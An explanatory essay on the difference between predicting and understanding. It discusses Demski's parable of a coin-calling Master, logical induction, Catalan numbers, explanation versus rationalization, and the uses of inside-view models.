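A well-defined hypothesis can also be affected by a different kind of hindsight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes philosopher Patrick Maher's thought experiment about two people and 100 coin tosses. One person watches the first 99 tosses, recites the results, and predicts that the last will be heads. The other gives the same list of 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both people have stated the same explicit hypothesis, but only the second gives us much reason to expect heads on the last toss, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method.

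Stating a hypothesis clearly stops people from changing what it predicts, but they can still choose the hypothesis to fit the data. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) defends preregistration on related grounds, for statisticians who judge a result by the error rate of the procedure behind it. Someone who runs twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. A reader who sees only the successful test can't tell that the others were run, even if that test is clearly stated.

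### Seeing where the model comes from

Suppose the Master stops making announcements and writes a book of Doctrines, which the followers memorise. The rules have no common theme, but anyone who applies them gets correct predictions. Demski compares the book to a physics textbook taken back to the Middle Ages with its equations turned into tables of numbers.

The Doctrines are well-defined, since every follower can look up what they predict. But they don't explain why the predictions come true, and they fail Valentine's third test because nobody could reconstruct a missing page from the others.

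Demski therefore makes a second proposal, that understanding is like knowing a proof. People may believe a theorem because they saw it in a textbook, but they don't understand it until they can prove it. With a scientific model, one can ask how the predictions follow from the model and how the model follows from something more basic. The Master's followers can derive predictions from the Doctrines, but they can't derive the Doctrines from anything more basic.

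For the more basic principles, Demski points to the standards that each field has learned to apply to its theories. The most elementary standard is to look for the simplest theory that fits all the observations, and nobody who followed it would arrive at the Doctrines. Demski admits that the distinction between basic principles and their consequences is fuzzy, because mathematicians can often exchange an axiom for a theorem. A follower could declare the Doctrines to be axioms and would then understand everything that follows from them, and we could object only that the axioms are extraordinarily ugly.

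A more realistic example is a trained neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that an automatic procedure adjusts to fit data. Anyone with the weights can compute the outputs. But someone who knew all the principles behind the network would still get different weights unless they used the same data, starting weights and procedure. Even then, they wouldn't learn from an exact copy why the weights had to come out that way. They would understand more if they knew the problem well enough to see why almost any successful network must have certain structures.

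Understanding therefore comes in degrees. A student can check each step of a proof with no idea why anyone would take it, while an experienced mathematician recognizes the same proof as a routine use of a familiar technique.

### When the answer is already fixed

There can be degrees of understanding even where a definition settles every answer, as with the Catalan numbers. Among other things, they count the ways to arrange n pairs of brackets so that each one closes properly. Three pairs can be arranged in five ways: `((()))`, `(()())`, `(())()`, `()(())` and `()()()`. Starting from one pair, the sequence begins 1, 2, 5, 14, 42.

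Mathematicians approach such a sequence much as scientists approach data. They look for patterns, guess how these continue, and test the guesses. One thing they hope to find is a closed formula, which here is

C(n) = (2n)! / (n! × (n + 1)!)

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

There is also a way to build each Catalan number from the earlier ones. The first bracket has to close somewhere, with some of the remaining pairs inside it and the rest after it. Counting C(0) as 1, this gives

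C(4) = C(0)C(3) + C(1)C(2) + C(2)C(1) + C(3)C(0) = 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14

| Method | Work needed for 40 pairs |
|---|---|
| List every arrangement | About 2.6 × 10^21 arrangements |
| Build each number from the earlier ones | 820 multiplications, and some adding up |
| Use the formula | About 80 multiplications and divisions |

Listing the arrangements at a million per second would take 83 million years, so the formula gives a bounded reasoner answers it couldn't otherwise reach. Demski considers this the formula's contribution to mathematical understanding, and logical induction rewards traders who reach such answers early.

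The Doctrines lacked an explanation, though, not speed. If the Master announced the Catalan formula without a proof, a trader who used it would make as much money as one who had proved it. Deutsch would presumably say of this formula what he said of the planetary one. The argument about where the first bracket closes shows why the numbers are what they are, and it gives a reason to trust the answer for 40 pairs, which nobody could check by counting.

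A good record is a weaker reason to trust a rule than an understanding of why the rule holds. For example, if straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, they divide the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points, but at most 31 for six. The rule that each new point doubles the number of regions had a perfect record through five points, but anyone who had tried to derive it would have found no reason for the doubling.

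### Is a hypothesis more than its predictions?

Demski concedes that logical inductors don't seem to reward this kind of understanding. If the copying trader and a trader who knew the Master's method placed the same bets, they would earn the same. Demski sees a slight advantage for explicit methods, which can earn credit from old evidence. That isn't quite a preference for understanding, and in any case Demski expects the best strategy to combine both kinds of reasoning.

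One reader had the more basic worry that Bayesian theory defines a hypothesis by its predictions, so it makes no sense to have a hypothesis without being able to tell what it predicts. Demski replied that people can refer to a hypothesis, and be confident in it, without having it. They might know of a program but have no copy, or have a copy in a language they can't run. Suppose someone owns a halting oracle and uses it to predict which programs will finish. Other people can believe the oracle is always right, but they can't make its predictions unless the owner lends it to them.

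The reply answers the objection, but it also exposes a weakness in the idea of being well-defined. Whether a hypothesis is well-defined depends on which inputs we allow. A weather model needs measurements before it predicts anything, and we don't call it ill-defined for that reason. If we count the Master's call as a measurement, then "the coin will land as the Master calls it" is a clear rule, and Kosoy's theory of partial hypotheses uses it in that form. Demski acknowledges that the oracle could count either as something its owner observes or as part of the owner's own procedure. It seems sensible to allow whatever inputs are available to the people judging the hypothesis, in which case the hypothesis about the Master becomes well-defined for each toss once the Master has called it.

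### Reasons that come after the conclusion

Demski's follow-up, *Explanation vs Rationalization*, is about when people may look for arguments for something they already believe. Arguments from someone who wants to reach a certain conclusion deserve less weight, like those of the clever arguer hired to sell the box. We might therefore ask people to give only the reasons that originally convinced them.

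Demski finds this too strict. A teacher should pick the clearest explanation rather than the one they heard first. A physicist may know at once what a gyroscope will do only from long experience with gyroscopes. The physicist can then work out an explanation from physical principles, which will be more useful to a listener even though it played no part in the original judgement.

According to Demski, such an explanation is acceptable because it's hard to argue from physical principles to a false conclusion, even for someone who wants to. Wishful argument is almost impossible in a formal proof, only slightly easier in physics, and easy in interior design, where an expert who has decided where the couch should go can probably find a reason to put it there.

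A commenter suggested a simpler account, that some evidence would be hard to find if the claim were false, however hard anyone looked. This explains the examples without mentioning gears. In theoretical computer science, a proof is something one can believe even when it comes from an adversary. But a proof guarantees only its own theorem, so an adversary who chooses which theorems to show can still mislead. Demski agreed that the commenter's account was part of the explanation, but thought that precise models also let people judge objectively how all their evidence bears on a claim, including evidence they already had.

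Other readers, some of them mathematicians, objected to Demski's remark that looking for a proof is usually a better use of time than spelling out the intuitions behind a conjecture. One of them had repeatedly spent days or months on calculations before asking why the conjecture had seemed true, and the answer often suggested a better approach. Demski admitted overstating the point. Someone's original reasons for believing a conjecture may be the best guide to a proof even if they are poor evidence for other people.

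A listener can also want an explanation without doubting the speaker. Demski suggests saying, "I trust you on things like this, but I don't have your models," which the Master's followers could also say.

### What a bounded reasoner can do with an explanation

A person who has the model can check a claim without first finding out how reliable its source is. Once we have seen the five gears, we don't need to look into Joe's record or count how many people agree with him.

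An inside view also lets people go beyond what the source told them. Deutsch's example is a forecast of wind. If the forecasters expect it because of a distant hurricane, a listener should take more precautions than if the cause is a nearby area of high pressure. A listener told only that it will be windy has to go back and ask about everything else that matters. *the value or lack of value of preregistration* (2020) quotes the psychologist Denny Borsboom saying more generally that a scientific theory lets people work out on paper what would happen in conditions that don't exist.

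Explanations also help people decide what to test. Nobody has tested whether eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, and Deutsch thinks this is right, because the claim comes with no account of how the cure would work and there are endlessly many others like it. This policy saves time, but it can also rule out treatments that work. Lemon juice cured scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamin C, and people who insisted on an explanation first would have gone without it.

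The greatest practical benefit of an inside view may be some warning of when to stop trusting a predictor. If followers know that the Master succeeds because an accomplice controls the coin, they will stop relying on the predictions as soon as a stranger takes over the tossing. Followers who know only the Master's record must wait for a mistake, and the first one may be about whether a mushroom is safe to eat.

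An inside view is not necessarily more accurate than a good record. Kahneman's colleagues knew their textbook project in detail, but their forecasts were less accurate than a forecast based on statistics from similar teams would have been. In the nineteenth century, physicists calculated that gravitational energy could have powered the Sun for at most 40 million years, which was too short for evolution. Yudkowsky points out that their theory was far more precise than the biologists', and that the biologists were right. But the physicists' calculation was open to inspection, so anyone who thought the Earth was older knew to question its assumption that the Sun had no unknown source of energy.
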